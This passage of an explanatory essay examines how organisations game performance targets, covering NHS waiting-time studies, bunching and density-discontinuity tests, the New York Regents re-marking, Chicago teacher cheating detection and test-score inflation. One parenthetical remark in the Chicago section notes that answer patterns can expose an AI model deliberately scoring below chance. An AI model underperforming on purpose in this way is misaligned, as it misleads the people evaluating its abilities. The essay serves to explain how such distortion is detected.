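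In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories were judged by the same output figures as the factory directors, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood, who compare the English government to Admiral Nelson putting a telescope to his blind eye, suspect that it had a similar motive for not checking its data.

### Ratchet and threshold effects

All the distortions so far make a result look better. Some responses to a target instead hold performance down.

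The Soviet directors who took care not to beat the plan by too much were responding to a *ratchet effect*, in which a good result this year raises next year's target. Researchers found the same effect in cost targets for English health care in the 1990s, where a manager who saved a lot of money one year could expect to have to save as much again the next.

A *threshold effect* occurs when results crowd near a fixed standard, as organisations below it improve and those well above it slip. Bevan and Hood point out that attempts to cure this effect tend to aggravate another, in which organisations hide what they can do, and vice versa. Basing each organisation's target on its own past results keeps pressure on good performers, but also gives them a reason to hide what they can do. A common target removes that reason, but puts no pressure to improve on those that already meet it.

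English ambulance services seem to have aimed to reach 75% of calls in time, and not much more. There were strong allegations that some of them met this target by moving depots from the countryside into towns. Suppose 80% of a service's calls come from towns and 20% from the countryside. If it reaches 90% of the urban calls in time but only 15% of the rural ones, it reports 75%, the same as if it reached 75% everywhere, so the overall figure doesn't show how poor the rural service is.

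The targets for planned operations were better designed in this respect. The government announced in advance each step in lowering the maximum wait from 18 months to 6, so a hospital that did well one year did not make its next target harder. Letting patients wait until just under the current limit did not help much either, because the limit would soon drop by three months and those patients would then be over it.

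### How much of the improvement was real?

Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how far the dramatic improvements were genuine, partly because hospitals and patients reported different waiting times. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004–05 left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember the time or count from when the ambulance arrived outside, so gaming may not explain the whole 19-point gap. The same survey had found 69% two years earlier, so patients reported an improvement too.

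#### England compared with Scotland

Propper and colleagues compared waiting times for planned operations in England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same period. The remainder is the effect of the English policy if the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Waiting times in the two countries had moved in parallel before the policy, which supports that assumption.

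The share of patients on the list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. For waits of more than 12 months, the difference was about 3 to 5 points. The policy combined targets that tightened each year, the threat of dismissal and publication of each hospital's results, and the study cannot show which of them reduced waits. More staff may also have helped. When the researchers allowed for the number of NHS employees per head, one estimate of the effect on six-month waits fell from 6.1 to 3.7 points.

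This study is especially useful because it used hospital discharge records as well as the official waiting lists. These records give the date of the decision to admit each treated patient and the date of admission. Neither government used them to judge hospitals against the waiting-time targets, so hospitals had less reason to distort them. Yearly averages calculated from the study's estimates show how the two sources compare for England.

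| English patients waiting longer than | Official lists, 1997–98 | Official lists, 2003–04 | Discharge records, 1997–98 | Discharge records, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28.3% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 18.4% |
| 9 months | 13.6% | 3.4% | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| 12 months | 4.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 2.9% |

The official lists show waits of more than 12 months disappearing, while the discharge records show them falling by a little over half. In percentage points, the fall in the discharge records is between two thirds and three quarters of the official fall, whichever waiting time is used.

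Some of the remainder has causes other than gaming. The discharge records include the time that patients spent suspended from the list, often for good reasons, and they leave out everyone who left the list without treatment. About 11% of English admissions had no recorded waiting time. But the discharge records still show a large change, and they should show little if hospitals had achieved the improvement mainly by altering their waiting lists.

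#### Treatment, removals and deaths

A hospital could still have shortened its waits by neglecting other patients. Propper and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 2008 study. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment and added 8% more to their waiting lists, so they had not simply turned new patients away. The number of emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change detectably.

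Among all patients admitted to English hospitals, the share who died within 30 days fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. Among emergency heart-attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of about 15.8%.

The researchers then compared English hospitals with one another. For each hospital, they calculated the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When this share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, removed 14 more from the list without admitting them and suspended 8 more. Hospitals thus responded to the pressure mainly by treating more patients. Removals without admission made up 14 of the 54 extra departures from the list, or 26%, compared with about 15% of departures in England in normal times.

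Propper and colleagues thought these removals and suspensions were probably harmless, either because they kept the lists accurate or because there were too few to affect patients' health overall. But they concede that their health measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and someone wrongly removed from a list may never have been treated.

#### England compared with Wales

Besley and colleagues made a similar comparison with Wales, using end-of-quarter waiting lists from every hospital trust in both countries from June 1999 to March 2006. They estimate that at a typical English trust, the 18-, 15- and 12-month limits eliminated waits longer than those limits, and the 9-month limit cut the number of patients who had waited between 9 and 12 months by 67%.

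Besley and colleagues also found that the number of English patients who had waited between three and nine months rose after the 18- and 15-month limits took effect. Hospitals had apparently treated people close to the limit first and left others waiting longer. The researchers estimate that the average wait in the first two years would otherwise have been up to a month shorter. The effect then shrank and had disappeared by the fourth year.

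The comparison with Scotland found little sign of this. Waits among the patients treated fastest rose by only about a day. For urgent cases, England and Scotland had begun to diverge before the policy, so that comparison can't settle the question. The two studies agree that very long waits fell. However, the Welsh comparison is weaker evidence that the reduction was genuine, because it relies on the same official lists that managers could lose their jobs over. If a trust had falsified its list, that would appear in the results as a success.

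Ambulance figures have had less of this kind of scrutiny. Besley and colleagues cite Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin's 2009 comparison of ambulance services across the United Kingdom as showing that public naming and shaming led to gaming there too. A third of English services had altered response times, so the reported jump towards 75% is less trustworthy than the fall in long waits for operations, which a separate set of records supports.

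### The four-hour target and deaths

Emergency departments are harder to study because no systematic records of waiting times exist from before the four-hour target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) works around this gap using data on 24.7 million visits to 184 departments from April 2011 to March 2013. The star ratings had ended by then, but hospitals still had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

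A large spike in departures just before four hours showed that the target affected behaviour. Gruber and colleagues used the shape of the distribution further from the limit to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. The target shortened the average stay of the patients it affected by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who would otherwise have left after the limit, but instead left before it, did so 59 minutes sooner on average.

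Staff could have produced the spike by typing in false times. The researchers checked the last digits of the recorded waiting times, which should be evenly spread if nobody has tampered with them, and estimated that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. These hospitals could have avoided the fines by falsifying a few more records.

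The target distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to order more tests and admit more patients. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, but the extra patients received hardly any additional treatment on the wards. Gruber and colleagues describe these admissions as placeholders meant to stop the clock on a patient's wait. They raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

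Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points among affected patients, a reduction of 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, estimates the effect at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone.

The researchers compared groups of patients to find out whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. For patients with more severe conditions, the target shortened waits by more than it did for others but did not raise admissions by more, and deaths fell further. On days when the wards were crowded, the target raised admissions by less than usual but shortened waits about as much, and deaths fell by at least as much. Both results suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the placeholder admissions.

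Deaths are a good check on the waiting times because they come from the national register, which an emergency department cannot edit. The comparison between patients is the weak point, because if staff had mainly hurried healthier patients through before four hours, deaths in that group would have looked low even if the target had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues found that the patients who were moved forward were about as old as the others and as likely to have come by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would hide a fall in deaths, not produce one.

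A later study of more than 5 million patients in England from 2016 to 2018 supports the same conclusion. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission to a ward was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. This is weaker evidence than the spike, because patients who are hard to diagnose may both wait longer and die more often.

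The four-hour target therefore both led to gaming and saved lives. Neither the placeholder admissions nor the waiting times alone would have shown both its benefits and its drawbacks. This result comes from hospitals that faced fines in 2011–13 and had computer systems built to track the target, so it may not hold for the first years of the star ratings.

### When targets with sanctions work

Gwyn Bevan helped to develop the star ratings as a director of the Commission for Health Improvement, the health service's regulator, then returned to the London School of Economics (LSE) and studied their effects. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, Bevan expects penalties to produce both improvement and gaming. He thinks they can work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate, as with hospital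 waiting times, ambulance response times and school league tables. When a target can only be a proxy for what matters, as in policing, gaming may make performance worse.

The evidence on planned operations fits this view well. Ambulance response times fit it less well, because they measure something important but services still manipulated them easily. The accuracy of even a time in minutes depends on who starts the clock, who decides what counts as an emergency and who can edit the record afterwards. It may be more useful to ask how many of these decisions the threatened organisation controls than to ask whether the measure is a proxy.

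Scotland later strengthened accountability for waiting times and caught up with England, according to LSE, which supports the view that the pressure had worked. But pressure cannot make up for a lack of capacity for long. *Improving access to treatment* (2024), by the health research charity Nuffield Trust, reports that in 2024 the English NHS was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in its constitution. It recommends a limited number of targets, based on how much care the service can provide.

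## Finding distortion in the reported figures themselves

The spike at eight minutes in the English ambulance records was visible in the reported times alone. A regulator with only the reported figures can look for similar traces, because people who alter results seldom reproduce the patterns of honest results. Each test below compares the reported figures with an estimate of how they would have looked without distortion, and most disputes about the tests are about that estimate.

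### Bunching at a threshold

To measure bunching, an analyst first sorts the results into narrow bins, for example one exam point or one minute wide, and counts the results in each. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around the threshold because the distorted counts there would shift the curve and make the distortion look smaller than it is. Finally, the analyst extends the curve across the window and compares it with the actual counts.

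Suppose the curve predicts 60 results in the bin just on the passing side of the threshold and 55 in the bin just on the failing side, but the reports contain 85 and 30. The passing bin has 25 too many and the failing bin has 25 too few, so somebody probably moved about 25 results from the failing bin to the passing bin. A regulator deciding how far to trust a narrow pass should use the share of narrow passes that are false, which is 25 out of 85, or 29%. The share of narrow failures that somebody turned into passes is higher, at 25 out of 55, or 45%.

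Chance alone makes a count of 60 vary by about 8 (the square root of 60) in either direction, so an excess of 25 is about three times the usual variation. The matching shortfall in the adjacent count makes chance an even less likely explanation. Small amounts of manipulation can be detected only in large samples. If somebody had moved only five results here, the counts would have been about 65 and 50, and nobody could have distinguished that from chance.

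The shortfall in results just below a threshold need not match the excess just above it. An organisation that leaves narrow failures out of its records, as the police did with unsolved complaints, creates a shortfall with no excess. An excess with no shortfall nearby suggests that the extra passes came from results well below the threshold.

Bunching cannot show which 25 results are false, and it misses distortion unrelated to a threshold. When the regulator in the simple model charged for each missing point, nearly every failing firm inflated its score by the same amount. This shifted most of the distribution toward higher scores and left only a small bump at the threshold.

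### The density discontinuity test

Economists developed a more formal test for a different purpose. They often compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, such as students who narrowly won or missed a scholarship, and assume the two groups are otherwise alike. This method, called the regression discontinuity design, fails if people can choose their side of the cut-off. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*, proposed checking whether the density of results, meaning how tightly they are packed at each value, jumps at the cut-off.

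The test starts with a histogram that has very narrow bins, none of which straddles the cut-off. On each side separately, the analyst fits a straight line to the heights of the nearby bins, giving the most weight to the nearest, and reads off the height at which the line reaches the cut-off. If these heights are *f*⁺ just above and *f*⁻ just below, the size of the jump is

*θ* = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻,

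which is zero when there is no jump. Its standard error is roughly

√((24/5)(1/*f*⁺ + 1/*f*⁻)/(*nh*)),

where *n* is the number of results and *h* is the width of the stretch that the analyst uses on each side. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence of a jump. Halving the standard error takes four times as many results.

McCrary applied the test to two kinds of vote. In about 17,000 popular elections to the US House of Representatives, the estimated jump at the point where the Democrat wins was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11, so there was no sign that either party could secure narrow wins for its candidates. In about 35,000 votes by members of the House, the jump at 50% was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.08, which means the density just above 50% was about 1.7 times the density just below. In the raw counts, proposals passed by one or two votes 2.6 times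 as often as they failed by one or two.

The result depends partly on the choice of *h*. For the votes in the House, an automatic rule would have used a stretch nearly four times as wide as the one McCrary chose after looking at the histogram. Later tests leave fewer such choices to the analyst. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, start from the share of results at or below each value and estimate how steeply it rises on either side of the cut-off. This needs no bins, so the analyst has to choose only the width. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) uses the distances between neighbouring results, which are shorter where results are crowded, and makes weaker assumptions about how smooth the density is.

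All these tests treat the score as continuous, but many reported scores are whole numbers. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) calls that assumption hard to defend in most applications and points to a 2017 test by Frandsen, which instead counts the units on each side of the cut-off.

The density can be smooth even when the figures have been manipulated. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark the exam that decides which pupils must attend summer school. If the teachers wrongly fail some pupils who would benefit from it and wrongly pass the same number who would not, the errors cancel out and the density stays smooth. The sample may also be too small for the test to detect a jump. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published studies, and over 44% of them could not rule out a 50% jump in density at the cut-off. A regulator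 who reads "no significant bunching" should therefore ask how large a jump the test could have missed.

### When honest effort produces the same pattern

The jump at 50% in House votes comes from real work to reach a threshold, not from miscounting. Members know one another's votes and can trade them, and a bill's supporters have little reason to bring it to the floor before they expect to win.

Most of the spike at four hours in English emergency departments occurred because staff did move patients out sooner. Retaking an exam can also produce bunching if candidates who narrowly fail try again until they narrowly pass and the records keep only the last attempt.

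Honest effort can create a sharp bunch only if people can see how close they are to the threshold while they still have time to act, and can control the result fairly precisely. A nurse who sees that a patient has been waiting for three hours and fifty minutes can still act, whereas a pupil who has handed in an exam paper can no longer affect the mark. Before treating a bunch as falsification, an analyst therefore needs information beyond the figures about who could still influence the result when it was close to the threshold, and how precisely.

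### The New York Regents exams

High-school students in New York State must pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100. The pass mark was 55 for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one, until the state phased out the lower mark for most students. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. Only the markers had the chart that converts raw marks into the final score, so a student could hardly aim for exactly 65. In maths and science, teachers had to mark a paper a second time if it scored between 60 and 64.

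In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) measured bunching in 1.6 million of these exams, which New York City students took between 2003–04 and 2009–10. They used only each student's first attempt in a subject, to exclude bunching from retakes. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the number of papers at each score, leaving out the scores that a teacher could easily lift over a pass mark, and averaged the excess above the mark and the shortfall below it. They estimated that teachers had raised about 44% of the scores near the pass marks, or about 6% of all the exams. The practice was common throughout the city, but its extent varied. Teachers raised 24% of the scores near a pass mark at the school at the 10th percentile, and 56% at the school at the 90th.

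If the second marking had only corrected mistakes, it would have lowered some scores and would not have stopped as soon as the student passed. In maths and science, nearly all of the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more mark on an essay usually adds four points to the final score, so a paper at 61 needs one extra mark to pass and a paper at 60 needs two. The papers missing from just below the pass mark were mostly those that needed only one. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

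The practice ended in two steps. In June 2010 teachers raised between 62% and 73% of the scores near the pass mark of 65. The *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the scores in February 2011, and that May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just failed. In June 2011 the share of scores raised was between 13% and 17%. In June 2012, 164 of the city's high schools took part in a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The estimated share at these schools fell to 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while at the other schools it stayed at 12%. By June 2013 every school used central marking and the manipulation had disappeared. It is unknown whether central marking would have been enough on its own, because no school tried it without the ban on re-marking.

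Pressure on schools is an obvious explanation for the manipulation. In 2002–03, a federal law introduced penalties for schools with poor results, and the city later began grading schools from A to F, based heavily on Regents pass rates. Dee and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. If it were right, the figures in the first column below would be clearly higher than those in the second.

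| Comparison | Scores near a pass mark that teachers raised: more pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After both systems began (2008–10), and before either (2001–02) | 42% | 60% |
| Schools that had missed the federal target, and schools that had met it | 44% | 44% |
| Schools with a city grade of D or F, and schools with an A or B | 43% | 42% |
| Schools offered bonuses for better results, and schools not offered them | 41% | 44% |

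The comparison of bonuses is the most convincing because it comes from an experiment that randomly assigned schools to the two groups. In the other comparisons, differences between years or schools could in principle mask an effect of pressure, but none of these comparisons suggests such an effect.

Dee and colleagues think that raising scores was a "cultural norm" among teachers who wanted to spare their students the consequences of narrowly failing. A department's habits persisted where the same teachers stayed, but largely disappeared where the staff changed completely. Manipulation at 55 also declined as that mark became less important for graduation, which suggests that the threshold mattered because of its consequences for students, not for schools. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements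 for a more advanced diploma.

The bunching is very strong evidence of manipulation, but it could not show whose penalty was behind it. Abolishing the school grades in 2008 in response to the spike would probably have changed nothing, whereas taking the marking away from the students' own teachers worked.

### Digit tests

Some tests use the digits of the reported numbers and need no threshold. According to Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of them start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

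Benford's law works best for numbers that range smoothly over several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns or the payments of a large company. It fails for numbers confined to a narrow range. Exam scores between 50 and 99 can't start with 1, so the test would flag every honest school. A company that charges the same fee thousands of times will also break the pattern without falsifying anything. Some falsified data will pass, because figures that follow the law still follow it after someone raises them all by 10%.

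For figures such as waiting times, last digits are more useful, as in Gruber and colleagues' check of English emergency records. That check works only if the times vary widely and nobody rounds them, but a busy nurse may innocently record times to the nearest five minutes. A digit test is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it is an easy way to choose records for closer inspection.

### Answer patterns in Chicago classrooms

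A teacher who fills in answers for a whole class may lift pupils well past any threshold, so their scores need not bunch just above it, but the answers can still reveal the cheating. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on the city's annual multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000. The data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each year's class separately. School staff could change answers because they collected the answer sheets and tidied them up before sending them in.

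The method first looks for scores that jump and then fall back. Pupils keep at least part of what a good teacher has taught them, but they lose a gain that exists only on the answer sheet. Jacob and Levitt rank every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, and again by the gain of the same pupils in the following year, and calculate

score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. A good teacher's class that ranks at 0.95, and whose pupils make ordinary progress the next year, at 0.50, scores 1.15. A class with ordinary gains in both years scores 0.50.

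The second step is to look for suspicious answers. From each pupil's other test scores and background, Jacob and Levitt estimate how likely the pupil was to give each possible answer to each question. They then rank the classes on four measures:

- **Identical blocks.** This is the least likely run of identical answers that any group of pupils in the class gave to consecutive questions. If ten bright pupils all get the first five, easy questions right, that is no surprise. If fifteen weak pupils give the same correct answers to the last five, hard questions, it is.
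- **Overall similarity.** Pupils in the class tend to give the same unexpected answers throughout the test.
- **Uneven similarity.** The pupils' answers agree closely on a few questions but not on the rest, as they would if a teacher had changed only those questions.
- **Hard questions right, easy ones wrong.** The analyst compares the pupils with others who had the same total score. (Odd patterns can also expose results that are too low, as when an AI model does worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test.)

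Jacob and Levitt square the four ranks and add them up.

Neither a jump and fall in scores nor a strange set of answers proves cheating, because among thousands of classes each will sometimes happen by chance. The third step is to count the classes that have both. Suppose that, of 1,000 classes, 5% have a large jump and fall, 5% have very unusual answers, and the two are unrelated in honest classes. Chance would then produce 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 classes with both. If there are 13, about ten of them need another explanation. The 2002 working-paper version of *Rotten Apples* shows that this subtraction gives a lower bound on the number of cheating classes, because some of them will not stand out on both measures. For their actual estimate, Jacob and Levitt allowed for a slight relationship between the two measures. They measured it among classes with only moderately unusual answers, where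 they expected few cheats, and extended it to those with the most unusual answers. The share of these classes with a jump and fall was far higher than that relationship predicted.

They estimated that cheating occurred on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes in a given year, depending on where they set the cut-offs. Their summary figure is 4–5%, or about 200 classrooms a year. They regard this as a minimum because the method can't detect a teacher who allows extra time, and because they deliberately ignored the common practice of filling in questions that pupils had left blank.

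When the researchers assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating. Real classes that looked suspicious in one other subject were about ten times as likely to look suspicious in a given subject as classes that looked suspicious in no others. This is hard to explain by chance, but it is what we would expect if the same teacher altered both tests.

#### The response to incentives

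In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school on probation that failed to improve risked closure and the dismissal or reassignment of its staff. The city also stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who fell short of a minimum score. Averaged across all classes, the rise in cheating was too small to be statistically significant. But in classes one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the share that cheated on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65 points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

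Cheating was also 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests. In Chicago, unlike in New York, manipulation therefore increased where schools were at risk of the penalty and was rarer where it took more work, as the simple model of misreporting predicts. The threat had this effect even though the city had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation.

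#### The 2002 retest

These results were only statistical inferences until Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago schools, read the research and invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes the outcome. Three to four weeks after the spring 2002 tests, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test and closely guarded the answer sheets. The 2003 scores did not exist yet, so the choice of classes depended on the gains and answers from 2002.

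The researchers predicted that scores would fall sharply in the first two groups below and change little in the last two. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Gain in reading, 2001 to 2002 | Change on retest, reading | Change on retest, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
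| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading within a month. Their pupils may have tried less hard on the retest because they knew it did not count for them, but pupils in the other groups knew this too, and their scores barely fell. The comparison also shows that officials can use the method to clear teachers as well as accuse them. Without looking at the answers, they would have had the same reason to suspect every class with a large gain.

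Anonymous tips put four more classes on the list. None looked suspicious enough for the statistical method to select, and their reading scores fell by 6.8 points.

The retest also let Jacob and Levitt see which measures had worked. Being in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted a fall of about 10 points. Being in the top 1% for identical blocks of answers, the most visually striking sign, predicted a fall of only 3 or 4 points, so the blocks were a fairly poor guide.

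Even after the retest, the most suspicious classes had gained 19.3 points in maths over the year, more than the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this is because their selection favoured classes with large gains, so it included some whose gains were real.

### False alarms

To see how often the original method would fail, Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets on a computer. The method caught the change in just under 60% of cases when they corrected six answers for half of a class, but in only 4% when they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class. They also simulated a good teacher who honestly raises the scores of half the class by six questions, and the method flagged this teacher for cheating 2% of the time.

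An error rate of 1% or 2% matters more when a larger share of classes is honest. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 classes cheat, and that a test catches 60% of the cheating classes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The test flags 30 of the 50 cheating classes and, on average, 9.5 of the 950 honest classes. About 76% of its flags (30 of 39.5) are therefore correct, and it misses 20 cheating classes.

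If only 1% of 1,000 classes cheat, the same test flags 6 of the 10 cheating classes and about 10 of the 990 honest ones, so only about 38% of the flagged classes cheated. If 5% cheated and the test wrongly flagged 2% of honest classes, that share would be 61%. An analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring more extreme evidence, but will then miss more of the cheating.

The same test is much better at estimating how common cheating is. It flags 3.95% of all the classes in the first example. If the analyst knows both error rates, the true share follows from

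(3.95% − 1%)/(60% − 1%) = 5%.

A regulator could use this figure to decide how far to trust an average gain across the whole city, without accusing any particular teacher.

Statistics alone are not enough to accuse individuals, and Chicago did not discipline anyone on that basis. It retested the suspicious classes, picked out 29 in which scores had fallen by more than a year's progress, and then visited the schools and checked the answer sheets for erasures. A 76% chance of being right is more than enough to justify retesting a class, but a city that dismissed the teachers of all 39 or 40 flagged classes would be dismissing nine or ten honest people.

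## Checking figures against a second measurement

Chicago's retest settled cases that the answer patterns had left unresolved. Analysts can check whole school systems, cities and car makers in the same way. They find a second measurement to which the penalty does not apply, and check whether the gap between the two figures grows when the penalty takes effect.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

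A gap at one moment, like the one between the emergency waits that English hospitals and their patients reported, proves little. Many innocent differences stay the same from year to year, so the analyst compares changes. If *R* is the reported result, *S* is the second measurement, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the penalty, then

growth in distortion = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

Checking figures against a second measurement uses the difference-in-differences method from the English waiting-time studies, with the second measurement as the comparison instead of Scotland. Suppose a state's pupils average 50 on the state test and 40 on a national test with the same scale. Four years after penalties begin, the averages are 65 and 45. The original 10-point gap may only mean that the national test is harder, and comparing the changes in the averages removes it. The state average rose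 by 15 points and the national one by 5, so 10 of the 15 points gained on the state test appear to be false.

The method assumes that the two measurements would have moved by the same amount without the penalty. If the national test covers only a third of the material that the state's teachers taught better, real improvement in teaching could produce the same figures. The method also misses any distortion present at the start.

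Scores on two tests can follow different trends even when little depends on either test. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, gives an example from Iowa in the 1970s, where the scores of the same groups of pupils fell nearly twice as fast on one standardised test as on another they took a year later. For this reason, Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, consider a simple comparison of trends on two tests useful only when the trends differ greatly.

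### Test-score inflation in American schools

The usual second measurement for American schools is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils in each participating state. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, and classroom teachers do not administer it, so they have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and punish schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores on it rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on the national NAEP test did not rise. After three years, the gains in fourth- and eighth-grade maths were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Differences in content are unlikely to explain these gaps, because the state legislature had required the state test to reflect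 the NAEP frameworks, which set out what NAEP covers. The maths gains could be entirely real only if NAEP had missed three quarters of them.

Texas had a similar system. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and its results affected the evaluation, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, using standard deviations because the tests have different scales. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP.

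Reading scores on NAEP rose about as much in the rest of the country as in Texas. But in fourth-grade maths, Texas improved clearly faster than the country, with NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 from 1992 to 1996. Gains on the state test were much larger, though they cover 1994 to 1998. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

#### How scores rise faster than knowledge

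Scores can become inflated without cheating. A test can cover only a small part of a subject, and if that part stays much the same every year, teachers can concentrate on it. Koretz describes two New York standards for eighth-grade algebra. Over four years, the state tested one six times and never tested the other. A teacher who dropped the second would have raised scores, but the pupils would have known less algebra than their results implied.

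Teachers can also coach pupils on the format of the questions. New York expected seventh-graders to be able to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Four of the five questions on this standard asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers. A pupil could answer these without knowing what an exponent is, by choosing the number with the largest raised figure and, if there was a tie, the one with the larger number in front.

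An audit of the answer sheets would find nothing wrong in either case. A different test can expose the problem because its questions cover other parts of the subject and take other forms.

#### Other explanations for the gap

Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues argue that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount every year, so it should not affect the gains. But a penalty can also make pupils try harder on the test that does count, and this happened when Chicago threatened to hold back low scorers. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that greater effort and test-specific skills accounted for most of the city's gains, and that pupils made no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam. Part of a gap between two tests can therefore come from effort rather than from cheating or new knowledge.

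The pupils who take the second test can change as well. Kentucky's NAEP reading average rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but Lauress Wise noted that the share of pupils excluded from it had risen from 3.9% to 8.9%. Wise estimated the effect of these exclusions using the state's own test, which the excluded pupils had also taken. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain remained after this check. In Texas, schools excluded more pupils with disabilities from NAEP over time, which would make the NAEP gains too large and hide some of the inflation in state test scores. Some Texan pupils were close to full marks on the state test, so its gains would have been larger if it had been harder.

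Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. They calculated how closely the results agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Tests compared | Agreement between pupils' scores | Agreement between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Written maths and multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Written maths and practical science | 0.53 | 0.71 |
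| Written maths and state maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State reading and state maths | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils who did well on the state test also tended to do well on the other tests. But a school's average on the state maths test gave almost no indication of its average on the other maths test. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this pattern if schools differ in how well they prepare pupils for one particular test. However, Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from the 20 schools, which were not a representative sample.

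Assigning tests at random is the best protection against differences between pupils. Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues did this in 1991 in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties. Four years after the district changed its test, third-grade maths scores were too high by half a school year.

#### How much of the gain was real

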